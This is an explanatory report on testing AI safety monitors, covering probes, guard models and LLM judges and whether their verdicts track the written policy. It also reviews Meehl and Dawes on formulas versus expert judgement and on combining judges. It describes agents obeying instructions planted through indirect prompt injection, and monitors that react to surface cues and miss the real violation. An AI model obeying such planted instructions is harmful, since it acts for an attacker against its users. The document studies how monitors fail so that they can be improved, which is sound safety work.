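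The probes still scored the harmful request above its legitimate match in 83–93% of pairs, so they would do fairly well on a test that checked only the direction of the change. But at the thresholds Schwarz had set on ordinary data to catch about 95% of harmful requests, they blocked 69–99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs. Scores overlapped so much across pairs that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 23–33%. A team should therefore report both the direction of each change and the verdicts at the threshold it will use.

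For three of the models, Schwarz also trained probes directly on matched pairs, and these did learn the distinction. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original training data could be separated entirely or almost entirely by topic. Language models wrote the candidate pairs and Schwarz reviewed them by hand, so error rates on real requests may differ.

### Deleting or swapping the rule

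Guard models with a fixed set of harm categories never receive the team's own rule, so their verdicts can't depend on it. For other monitors, the simplest way to test whether the verdicts depend on the rule is to delete the rule and see whether the verdicts change.

The main experiment in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* did this with a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model. The probe averages the activations for compliant cases and for violations, then scores a new case by its position along the line between the two averages. Each test case combined a rule with a scenario, and the cases came from 20 domains, such as data protection, finance and platform rules. The researchers refitted the probe for every version of the input.

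| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule caused no significant drop in any domain. On four larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average AUROC by less than 0.004.

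This result shows that the probe didn't need the rule. The probe might still be able to use a rule when the answer depends on it, but these cases can't test that, because the scenario alone nearly always revealed the answer. A stronger test changes the rule so that the correct verdict changes too.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran such a test on guards that receive a list of rules. It took unsafe cases and removed only the rule that each case violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

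Li and colleagues built their own guard, Latent Policy Guard, to tie each verdict to a particular rule. The August 2026 audit ran a similar test on it, using 200 violations, each presented with the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. The guard flagged 182. Removing the violated rule changed 44.5% of those verdicts to safe, but replacing it with a rule that allowed the same conduct changed only 7.1%, or 13 cases. Yet the guard had cited the right rule's position in the list 91–95% of the time.

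A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that a verdict depends on what the cited clause permits. The guard may have reacted to the presence of a rule on the topic, regardless of what the rule allowed. On DynaBench, the guard scored higher with no policy (0.913) than with the correct one (0.681), probably because the policy text left less room for the conversation in the guard's limited input.

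### Cases that should not change

A monitor that reversed its verdict after every policy edit would pass all of these swap tests. The test set therefore needs controls, cases whose correct verdict stays the same after the edit. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested their guard on 30 cases whose correct answer changed when they edited a rule and 30 whose correct answer did not. The guard gives two outputs, "safe or unsafe" and "compliant or violation".

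Testing only the changed cases or only the controls would have hidden one output's errors. The safe-or-unsafe output was right on all 30 changed cases but only 24 controls, because it labeled six lawful cases of 14-day data retention unsafe. The compliant-or-violation output was right on all 30 controls but only 21 changed cases. When the researchers tightened a retention limit from 90 days to 30, this output still labeled all six cases that now broke the rule "compliant".

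Average accuracy can hide the same fault. When Hu and colleagues split one category of action into finer ones, the guard was right on 20 of 24 actions, but the split mattered for only four of them, and the guard got all four wrong.

Someone also has to work out the correct verdict under each version of the rule, and a small edit to the rule can change that verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that tries to perform a forbidden operation and fails. The failed attempt breaks a rule against *attempting* the operation but not a rule against *completing* it.

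### Changes in wording and changes in meaning

A judge's verdicts should change when a policy's meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both requirements on five prompted language-model judges, which assessed records of what AI agents had done. Four were small, cheap models of the kind developers often use for this job. The fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was much stronger.

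The researchers changed the policy's meaning by replacing a strict version with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". This changed 32–71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe. These judges do respond to the policy, but the result doesn't show that the *right* verdicts changed, since a judge that became more lenient about everything would produce the same pattern.

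The researchers changed only the wording by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning in six respects, including scope and exceptions. The researchers also ran identical prompts three times, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed in 6.8% of these comparisons. Without this baseline, the model would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording.

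With the baseline subtracted, moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and rearranging sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more often than when the researchers reran the same prompt. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the policy changed 2.5–10.5% of the small judges' verdicts.

Every judge that Weng and colleagues tested changed at least three times as many verdicts when the meaning changed as when the change was cosmetic, so their figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. The cosmetic effect still matters to anyone who relies on individual verdicts, because for the four small judges, between 18% and 43% of the verdict changes in the rewrite tests happened on clear-cut cases under rewrites that kept the meaning.

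The researchers also combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is best. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70, because a larger share of its changes under equivalent rewrites (31%) fell on clear-cut cases. Random variation could account for that share, since rewriting caused no extra changes for GPT-5.6-sol. The separate measurements are more informative than the combined score, but they also depend on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the small judges to rewording under one base policy and the most sensitive under another, so a team should run this test on the policy it will use.

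### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

Swapping the rule while the scenario stays fixed can leave a shortcut. If the strict rule always makes the case a violation and the permissive rule always makes it compliant, a monitor can ignore the scenario and respond only to how strict the rule is. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a probe trained on 208 such pairs reached an AUROC of 0.87, while the same kind of probe trained on data without this shortcut scored 0.51.

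Combining two rules with two scenarios removes the shortcut if neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the answer by itself. Suppose a team tries this with data retention. One rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the other within 500. In one scenario the company keeps the data for 30 days, and in the other for 400.

| | Kept for 30 days | Kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
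| Limit of 90 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Limit of 500 days | Compliant | Compliant |

Only one of the four cells should be flagged, so a monitor that never flags anything gets three right. A monitor can also get all four right without comparing any numbers, by giving one point for the stricter limit and one for the longer retention, then flagging any case that scores two.

Choosing different numbers doesn't help. The verdicts would have to reverse, so that only 400 days broke one limit and only 30 days broke the other. But 400 days exceeds any limit that 30 days exceeds.

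The team can fix the design by giving each rule a separate limit for each kind of data and swapping the limits between the rules. Rule A allows 90 days for customer records and 500 days for security logs, and Rule B reverses these limits. Both scenarios now use the same 400-day period and differ only in the kind of data.

| | Customer records kept for 400 days | Security logs kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
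| Rule A | Violation (limit 90) | Compliant (limit 500) |
| Rule B | Compliant (limit 500) | Violation (limit 90) |

Each rule and each scenario now appears once with a violation and once without. To get all four cells right, a monitor has to identify the kind of data, find the limit for that kind in the rule and compare it with 400.

Adding points no longer works. Let the rules contribute *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> to the score and let the scenarios contribute *b*<sub>C</sub> (customer records) and *b*<sub>S</sub> (security logs). The two violations are on the left and the two compliant cases on the right:

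$$(a_A + b_C) + (a_B + b_S) = (a_A + b_S) + (a_B + b_C)$$

A weighted sum with separate signals for the rule and the scenario fails this test, whatever its weights. It always gives the two violations the same total score as the two compliant cases, so the violations can't both score higher than the compliant cases.

A simpler design keeps the 30-day and 400-day scenarios and contrasts a 90-day *maximum* with a 90-day *minimum*. Its four cells are balanced, but the test is easier because a monitor could pass by detecting only whether the rule sets a maximum or a minimum and whether the period is long or short.

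### Results on the crossed benchmark

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* built 800 cases across eight domains, in 200 sets of four with swapped limits. One set concerns dormant bank accounts, with different balance limits for retail and institutional customers. Software calculated every label by comparing the number in the scenario with the applicable limit, so no label depended on a rater's judgement. Random guessing gets all four cases in a set right 6.25% of the time, and a detector that ignores the rule never does.

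| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Probes fitted to ordinary compliance data | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on crossed data | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

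On the ordinary compliance benchmark, Latent Policy Guard had an AUROC of 0.943 and the main probe had 0.952. These scores did not predict that both would perform close to chance when the answer depended on combining the rule with the scenario.

The judge that reasoned first did far better, but the researchers ran it on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one run. It also used much more computation than the judge that answered immediately. The result shows that the benchmark is solvable, but not that a monitor needs step-by-step reasoning to follow a rule, or that such reasoning is enough.

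The detectors in the table also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might follow the rule without writing out its reasoning. Every answer in the benchmark also depends on one particular skill, comparing numbers, so a detector could find the right limit and still get the comparison wrong.

Poor arithmetic might also explain part of the 7.1% result for Latent Policy Guard, since those cases came from the same benchmark. But it can't explain why the guard still called more than half of the cases unsafe after the researchers removed the violated rule, leaving no limit to compare with.

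### Comparing with a bag of words

A bag-of-words model takes little compute to train and provides a baseline that a monitor should beat. A team can train one on the rule, one on the scenario and one on both, using the monitor's training and test cases. If any of them scores close to the monitor, the test gives little reason to think the monitor does more than count words.

On the ordinary compliance cases in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the probe scored 0.952 and the bag-of-words baseline scored 0.896. But the researchers also tried a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews, and it averaged 0.914. Much of the probe's apparent success at detecting regulatory violations may therefore have come from detecting bad news. Before running any experiments, the researchers had required the probe to beat the best simple baseline significantly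 in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in only 11.

They also found that an AUROC of 0.5 was the wrong figure for chance, because their method tries every layer of the model and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. Random directions selected the same way reached an average AUROC of 0.71. A team that tries many layers or settings should put a random baseline through the same search.

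Word counts are less useful where software checks the label directly. On IFEval, a benchmark of whether responses follow instructions about form, a bag of words scored only 0.574, and the probe did little better at 0.628.

### Exposure to an attack and the unsafe action

A monitor can also mistake a dangerous situation for dangerous behaviour. AI agents that use software tools often read emails and web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. This is called indirect prompt injection. Some agents obey the instructions and others ignore them. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, October 2026) tested whether probes detect the attack or the agent's coming decision to obey it.

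Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent on 280 simulated office tasks, 40 of which contained no attack. In the rest, the agent resisted the attack 99 times and chose an unsafe action 141 times. Sinha trained a probe in the usual way, to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others, then tested it separately on two questions.

The probe distinguished attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Among attacked cases, it predicted the coming unsafe action with an AUROC of only 0.672. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the action, but also all 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 18 of the 40 clean ones, so about 45% of its flags were false alarms. Testing the probe only on unsafe cases would have missed these false alarms.

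Sinha then retrained on attacked cases alone, so the presence of an attack could no longer separate the two classes. The same kind of probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. A bag-of-words model on the visible text did just as well, at 0.855, while a weaker text model scored 0.793. If Sinha had tried only the weaker text model, the activations would have seemed to contain information that the text lacked. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both training and test sets, the logistic probe scored 0.795 and the bag-of-words model 0.780.

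What a probe learns from mixed training depends on the data. With Mistral-7B, the probe learned to predict the unsafe action (0.835) but tended to score attacked-but-safe cases below clean ones. This may be because nearly nine in ten of its "not unsafe" examples were attacks that the agent had resisted. With OLMo-2-7B, the probe learned to detect both the attack and the coming action. A team can't assume which kind of probe it has, so it needs to test attack detection and action prediction separately.

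Asking the agent's own model doesn't solve the problem either. When Sinha showed Qwen the same text and asked how likely it was to comply, its answers predicted its next action with an AUROC of only 0.615, though it detected attacks almost perfectly (0.985). A team that tested a prompted judge only on attacked and clean cases could therefore get excellent results from a judge that predicts unsafe actions poorly.

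All three agents were small models run on one simulated benchmark. Sinha retrained the probes only on attacked cases and did not measure how often they would raise false alarms on clean traffic.

The original probe suits a policy of sending every attacked session to a reviewer, but not one of blocking only unsafe actions, so whether it is faulty depends on the stated criterion. Similarly, a monitor for the companion chatbot could learn to detect distressed users instead of harmful replies, even if it is trained with accurate labels to separate harmful conversations from all others. The team can check this by measuring the monitor's AUROC among vulnerable users alone, where a monitor that detects only vulnerability would score about 0.5.

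## What research on expert judgement and simple formulas shows

A team whose trained monitor contradicts a written criterion could set the monitor's weights by hand instead. Psychologists and sociologists have compared human judgement with simple formulas since the 1920s, and people often cite the results in favour of hand-set rules. This research covers three separate comparisons: experts against formulas, fitted weights against hand-set weights, and simple models against complex ones. Evidence that a formula predicts better than an expert, for example, doesn't show whether the formula's weights should come from data or from people.

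### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether trained people or statistical rules predict better from the same information. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that this question covers only cases where the prediction is a choice among a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and where a machine can read the data. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

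The earliest study Meehl found was about parole in Illinois. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. He compared this sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep parole were correct 86% of the time for the sum, and 85% and 80% for the two psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would break parole were correct 51% of the time for the sum, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. Neither psychiatrist matched the sum on both kinds of prediction, even though only they could answer "uncertain".

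Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, set two conditions for comparing an expert with a formula fairly. Both must judge from the same data, although they may have learned from different past cases. Researchers must also test the formula on cases not used to build it, because a formula can fit chance patterns in the data it was built from. A team comparing reviewers with a monitor should therefore give both the same transcripts, all from conversations the monitor never trained on.

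The best-known meta-analysis is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), which covered 136 studies from psychology and medicine. "Mechanical" means any fixed procedure, whether or not its weights came from data. The procedure was about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. It was substantially more accurate in 46% of the studies, the experts were in 6%, and the two were about equal in 48%. A 2006 meta-analysis that Recht also cites covered 48 predictions, and statistical methods did better in 52% of them and clinicians in 10%. So in many settings a formula will only match the experts, and the reason to use it is that it costs less and treats identical cases the same way.

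The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), explains the pattern by arguing that people are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining many pieces of information. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

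This suggests that reviewers or language-model judges should report what a conversation contains, and that a formula should combine their answers. However, dividing the work this way can lead to harsher judgements. When Balagopalan and colleagues asked people only whether each feature was present, the answers implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly.

### Broken legs

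Meehl's most famous example is an exception, where a person should overrule the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Similarly, a monitor's reviewer might see that "I'm going to kill him tonight" refers to an opponent in a video game, even though the product's formula has no signal for games.

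Meehl accepted that experts can spot such cases, but he responded to their claims of an exception by counting how often those claims were right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct conclusions than incorrect ones.

A reviewer who catches every broken leg can still easily make the verdicts less accurate overall. Suppose a formula is right about 800 of 1,000 conversations, and a reviewer reverses 100 of its verdicts. Ten of these are the real broken-leg cases, where the formula was wrong. The other 90 are ordinary cases, where the formula was right 80% of the time, so reversing them corrects 18 mistakes and introduces 72. In total, the reviewer fixes 28 verdicts and spoils 72, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 75.6%. With only two possible verdicts, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if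 the reviewer is right in more than half of the overruled cases.

Dawes suggests that people don't notice the damage because they remember their successful exceptions and forget the others, and because some predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a waiter who expects a poor tip gives worse service and then gets a poor tip. Exceptions also affect other people. When a committee admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. In a review queue, moving one conversation up moves others down. A team that lets reviewers overrule its monitor should record every reversal and later adjudicate a random sample.

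### Hand-set weights against fitted weights

The experts in these studies usually lost to formulas with weights fitted to past outcomes. Dawes's 1979 paper asks how much those fitted weights matter. The method it tests has four steps:

1. People choose signals that they believe are related to the outcome.
2. They decide which way each signal points and reverse any that point the wrong way, so that a higher value always predicts more of the outcome.
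3. They put the signals on a common scale by subtracting each signal's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. They add the signals up, with a weight of 1 on each.

The equal weights in the last step are called *unit weights*. Without the scaling in step 3, the signal with the largest spread would have the most influence on the total. If one signal runs from 0 to 500 and another from 0 to 4, the second hardly affects the unscaled total.

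Dawes came to unit weights by accident, while testing his own explanation of an earlier finding. Researchers had found that a linear model fitted to an expert's judgements often predicts outcomes better than the expert does. In 1971 Dawes explained this by saying that the model keeps the expert's sound principles and removes the effects of headaches and boredom. To check, he later asked an assistant to build models whose weights had the right signs but random sizes. These did about as well as the models of the experts, and Dawes wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that his earlier explanation was wrong.

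The 1979 paper reports results for five tasks. Each figure is a correlation with the true outcome, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no linear relationship. Each figure in the random column is an average over 10,000 models for that task.

| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
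| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | — |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. There is less evidence comparing them with fitted weights than there appears to be, because the two rows on grades cover the same 90 students and the same ten signals. Equal weights therefore beat fitted weights in two separate comparisons and clearly lost in one. The 0.19 for faculty ratings is also approximate, since only 23 of the 111 students had comparable admissions scores.

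The amount of data explains much of the difference. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per signal before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The data on grades had 9 students per signal. For the faculty ratings, the researchers fitted weights to half the sample, which left about 18 students per signal. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 signals, or 78 patients per signal, and the fitted weights scored 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

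### When equal weights lose little

Two formulas that weight the same signals differently can still give nearly the same ranking. Suppose the best possible formula for two signals on a common scale is $2x_1 + x_2$, and a team uses $x_1 + x_2$ instead. If the signals have a correlation of *r* with each other, the correlation between the two formulas is

$$\frac{3\sqrt{1+r}}{\sqrt{2(5+4r)}}$$

The table compares this with the result of giving the second signal the wrong sign, so that the team uses $x_1 - x_2$.

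| Correlation between the signals | Equal weights | Equal sizes, wrong sign on the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Multiplying an entry by the best formula's correlation with the outcome gives the correlation the team would get. If the best formula has a correlation of 0.50 and the signals are uncorrelated, equal weights give 0.47, while the formula with the wrong sign gives 0.16. Misjudging a signal's importance by a factor of two lowers the correlation very little, but getting its direction wrong lowers it a lot.

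The sizes of the weights matter less when two signals are positively correlated, because extra weight on one has much the same effect as extra weight on the other. When the signals are negatively correlated, the total depends more on which one has the larger weight. At a correlation of −0.9 between the signals, an equally weighted total has a correlation of only 0.57 with the best formula.

Selection can make signals negatively correlated. Dawes notes that signals such as grades and test scores tend to be negatively correlated among admitted students, presumably because someone with poor grades needed high test scores to get in. Conversations that reach a reviewer are also selected. If each got there because at least one signal was high, the signals will be more negatively correlated among reviewed conversations than in all traffic. A team that compares weighting schemes only on reviewed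 conversations may then overestimate how much the exact weights matter.

Wainer (1976) argues in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the true weights are known. For uncorrelated signals with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving every signal a weight of 0.5 loses an average of 1/48 of the outcome's variance per signal. (Wainer gives 1/96, an arithmetic slip.) The result covers fewer cases than Wainer's conclusion suggests, because about four uncorrelated signals with such large weights would usually explain more than all of the variance, which is impossible. It also assumes that no signal is much more important than the rest.

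Sample size comes in because fitting weights adds errors of its own. For *k* normally distributed signals and *n* cases, ordinary regression adds an error on new cases of about

$$(1-R^2)\,\frac{k}{n-k-1}$$

where *R*² is the share of the outcome's variance that the best formula explains. Take ten uncorrelated signals, half with a true weight of 0.2 and half with 0.1. The best formula explains 25% of the variance and equal weights explain 22.5%, so equal weights lose 2.5 percentage points. Fitting loses more than that until the team has about 310 cases.

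Now suppose that one of the ten signals has a true weight of 0.5 and the other nine are irrelevant. The best formula still explains 25% of the variance, but equal weights explain only 2.5%, because nine parts of the sum are noise. Fitted weights now do better with as few as 45 cases. A safety monitor can easily face this situation. If one signal is a credible threat to a named person and the other nine are mild signs of rudeness, an equally weighted sum mostly reflects rudeness.

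Under Wainer's conditions, people should also drop any signal whose direction they don't know. If a fitted model still has a negative weight after people have coded every signal so that higher values should predict a higher outcome, they should look for a suppressor, a signal that only corrects for its overlap with another. Had the companion chatbot's team followed this advice, they would have investigated the negative weight on vulnerability before launch.

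### Simple models against complex ones

The studies of unit weights compared one weighted sum with another, so they don't show whether a weighted sum is better than a neural network or any other model that can learn curves, thresholds and interactions. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction.

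Weighted sums do well partly because people prepare the signals so that raising any one of them moves the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Dawes calls this a *conditionally monotone* relationship. For example, a higher score on a schizophrenia scale makes psychosis more likely whatever else the test shows. The raw text of a conversation lacks this property, because a word like "pills" can make a reply more or less dangerous depending on the words around it. A simple formula therefore can't replace the guard model that reads the text, and can only combine signals that a person or a model has already extracted.

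A simple model may also hold up better when conditions change. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare an ideal linear model with an ideal flexible one. Both learn the same linear part, which stays valid when they move to a new setting. The flexible model also learns a nonlinear part, $g_s$, from the setting where it trained. In the new setting, the true nonlinear part is $g_t$. If the signals have the same distribution in both settings, the flexible model's squared error minus the linear model's is

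$$E[g_s^2] - 2E[g_s g_t]$$

Suppose the flexible model has learned an interaction that moves its predictions up or down by 0.2, so the first term is 0.04. If the same pattern holds in the new setting at 30% of its old strength, the difference is 0.04 − 0.024 = +0.016, and the linear model is more accurate. At 70% strength, the difference is −0.016, and the flexible model is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at half strength. A flexible monitor can therefore be worse than a linear one after a chatbot update even though what it learned is still partly true, and testing on a random split of data from the old version won't reveal the problem.

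Lin and colleagues stress that simple models offer no protection when the relationship that changes is itself linear. Simple models don't protect against a biased label either. The companion chatbot's weight of −0.31 on vulnerability came from the simplest possible model, with a single signal, and choosing logistic regression over a neural network would not have changed the weight's sign.

### How the scoring favours formulas

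Recht accepts the evidence that formulas usually beat experts but argues that the contest is "rigged", because it judges predictions by their average score. Suppose ten conversations have identical signals and three of them ended in harm. A predictor that sees only those signals has to give all ten the same probability, *p*. Its average squared error is

$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2 = 0.21 + (p-0.3)^2$$

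which is lowest when *p* is 0.3, the rate of harm in the group. The same holds for every group of identical cases, and scoring rules other than squared error also make the best prediction depend only on the group's rate. Once everyone agrees to score by averages, the ideal predictor is a table of past rates, provided the future resembles the past. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of metric fixes the best method.

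Recht's algebra proves less than the word "rigged" implies. It shows that the *best possible* rule is statistical, but the formulas in Dawes's table were not the best possible, and some had random weights. The choice of metric doesn't guarantee that crude sums will beat trained psychologists, who were free to estimate the same rates from experience and could have tied. They usually did worse, which is an empirical finding about human judgement. Meehl's answer about exceptions applies here too, because if nobody counts how often experts are right, we can only take their word for it.

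Recht's point that averages leave things out still holds. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that nobody recorded as an outcome, and the person affected by a decision cares more about that decision than about the average. Recht also warns that formulas go out of date and that people who defer to them can lose their own expertise.

Average accuracy can be the wrong measure even when the predicted outcome is the right one. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises medical researchers for treating prediction as a goal in itself, when the point of predicting an illness is to choose a treatment. If a doctor should treat whenever the risk exceeds some threshold, only errors that cross the threshold change the decision. Similarly, suppose a safety team should review any conversation with more than a 10% risk of harm. If a monitor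 scores a 30% risk as 50%, the team still reviews the conversation, as it should. If the monitor scores a 12% risk as 8%, the error is a fifth of the size, but the team doesn't review a conversation that it should.

Critics of Dawes's early work objected that correlations ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that the critics had not specified any weighting of mistakes that would make the experts outperform the formulas, and that a school with a fixed number of places only needs a good ranking of applicants. This reply suits a review queue with a fixed number of slots, but not a monitor that blocks conversations by itself, which also needs the right threshold.

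### Combining AI judges

Teams that use several AI judges also have to choose how to weight them, and they usually take a plain average. When Barrios and Barrios averaged two small models in their audit of situational-safety benchmarks, this removed almost all of the labelling error that a better shared threshold could have fixed, though it was unclear whether the pair ranked scenes better than the stronger model alone. However, *aipsy-judge* shows that averaging can also hide danger.

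In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. The models all received the same prompt and scored each message from 0 to 5 on measures such as empathy and crisis handling. The table shows how often each model gave a failing score, as a share of the messages to which the measure applied.

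| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Boundaries with the user | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Safety of advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In one conversation, a user was holding blades. The chatbot was warm but did not escalate, offer any resources or involve the parent who was there. Gemini gave it 5 out of 5 for crisis handling, and the average of the three judges was above 3, so it did not count as a failure, which requires a score below 2.5. When one judge gives a 5, the average falls below 2.5 only if the other two scores add up to less than 2.5, so even two failing scores of 2 would produce a passing average of 3.

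This doesn't contradict the research on unit weights. Dawes put every signal on a common scale before adding, which would have removed a judge's general leniency, whereas Keeman and Keeman averaged raw scores. But rescaling can't fix a judge that gives its top mark to a dangerous reply. A few such cases also barely change a correlation over a whole dataset, though a safety team may care about little else. If the policy is that one serious failure is enough, the rule that fits is to act on the lowest score, or on the second lowest if single judges raise too many false alarms.

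The same judges agreed much more often on the simpler question of whether a crisis was present at all, splitting on only 6.8% of messages. Claude raised the most crisis flags, on 16.2% of messages. Based on the published rates, flagging a message whenever any judge did would have flagged at most 17.5%. This would avoid depending on one model while adding at most 1.3 percentage points, a small increase. However, these scenarios were written to escalate, and ordinary traffic should contain far fewer crises.

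Keeman and Keeman replaced the plain average with separate weights for each measure, which they chose by comparing the judges with a psychologist. For crisis handling, they gave GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 0.45 each and Gemini 0.10. The average error against the psychologist fell from 0.74 points to 0.52. This is weak evidence for the exact weights, because the psychologist was one person who had helped design the test, only about 11 crisis messages had scores, and they measured the improvement with the same comparison they had used to choose the weights. The large differences in failure rates, which come from all 3,000 messages, are better evidence that the judges are not interchangeable.

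On two measures, Keeman and Keeman deliberately chose weights that departed from the psychologist's judgements. He had said that his medical background made him lenient about advice, and that he tolerated more warmth in a crisis than he otherwise would. They preferred the stricter AI judges for a screening tool. This may well be sensible, but agreement with the psychologist is no longer a test of whether the weights on those measures are good, because the weights reflect a decision about how strict the tool should be.

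### Disputed outcomes

For every task in Dawes's table, the researchers accepted a diagnosis, a grade, a faculty rating or a number from a known formula as the true outcome. The studies behind the meta-analyses also needed an accepted outcome to compare the accuracy of experts and formulas. These findings support using a consistent rule and not worrying much about exact weights. They don't show that hand-set values are better than fitted ones when people disagree about the outcome.

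The companion chatbot's fitted monitor does better than the rule that puts vulnerable users first when the team judges both against upheld complaints, but worse when the team judges them against actual harm. A psychologist making this comparison in 1979 would have had to choose one of these outcomes first, and that choice would have determined the result.

One of Dawes's arguments for linear models can mislead a safety team. According to the 1972 paper, errors in the recorded outcome do no lasting damage because they shrink all the weights by the same factor, so the weights keep their relative sizes. This is true when the errors are random, but not when the recorded outcome is complaints that miss far more of the harms to vulnerable users than of the harms to others.

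Dawes recommends unit weights even when nobody can measure the outcome. A graduate school might want students who will flourish over their careers. It can't observe that for decades, but it can still choose signals that probably go with success and add them up. This advice is reasonable, but it extends the evidence to a case that the evidence can't test. It also depends on people knowing whether each signal counts for or against the outcome, and a safety team may be wrong about one.

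The closest historical parallel to a disputed safety policy is a decision about police ammunition. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers named three goals: stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury, and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet against these goals without deciding how much each goal mattered.

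The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three criteria equally. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. No later outcome could have shown that equal weights were correct, because the dispute was about how to trade one aim against another. All but eight of the bullets were beaten by another bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any positive weights would have chosen one of those eight. The choice therefore depended more on agreeing on the aims and getting honest ratings than on the weights.

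Equal weights are a compromise between people who disagree about priorities, so a team that has already written down a priority shouldn't use them by default. If each signal gets one point, vulnerability counts in the right direction, but any two other signals together still outweigh it.

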